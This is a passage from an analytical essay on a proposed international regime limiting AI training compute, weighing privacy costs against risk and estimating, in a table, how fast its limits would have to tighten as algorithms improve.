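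Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development is the greater threat to freedom. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear plants, restricts nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. They also say that keeping the regime's powers narrow and being open about their use would reduce abuse.

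This reply will convince people who expect superintelligence soon. People who doubt it would be accepting a definite loss of privacy to prevent a danger they think is remote. The nuclear comparison also has limits, because hardly anyone owns a reactor, while programmers all over the world do AI research on ordinary computers. The reply is strongest for the rules as first proposed, which would require owners of large clusters to accept inspections. It becomes much weaker if the limits fall far enough to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and might not be possible.

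### Would the limits have to keep tightening?

The limits would have to keep falling unless research on training methods nearly stopped. The proposal starts with some margin, because its training limit of 10^24 FLOP is about a five-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a run at that limit would match Grok 4 after 5.7 years. The authorities could then lower the limits on training and on clusters at the same rate. But after another 2.5 years the 16-chip cluster limit would fall to a single H100, and soon after that it would cover powerful home computers.

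The table compares that pace with two slower ones. The last row assumes a research ban cuts progress to a tenth of the threefold pace, in line with Scher's most pessimistic guess about how much research would continue.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until a 10^24 FLOP run matches Grok 4 | Further years until the cluster limit reaches one H100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 2.5 | 8 |
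| 1.9-fold, as in Patel and Han's small models | 9.7 | 4.3 | 14 |
| 1.12-fold, a tenth of the threefold pace | 57 | 25 | 82 |

These periods start in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, so more than a year has already passed. The last row is probably too hopeful, because cutting the number of researchers by 90% may not cut progress by as much. Those who remain could concentrate on the best ideas and use AI agents to test them. One discovery as large as the transformer would also take nearly two years off the period in the first row.

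The first two rows may also be too pessimistic in another way. Grok 4 did not escape human control, so a regime meant only to prevent that danger could wait longer before tightening its limits. Methods that work best in huge training runs would also help less in small ones. But a regime meant to prevent AI from helping with weapons may not be able to wait at all, since people can already download models from late 2025 or equivalent ones.

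The proposal allows for these changes. Its technical body would test the models that developers train legally, and if their abilities rose without more compute, that would show that methods were still improving. In an emergency, its director could immediately lower the limits for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep the lower limits. Agreement would get harder as the limits fell, because each reduction would apply the rules to more businesses, universities and eventually private homes.
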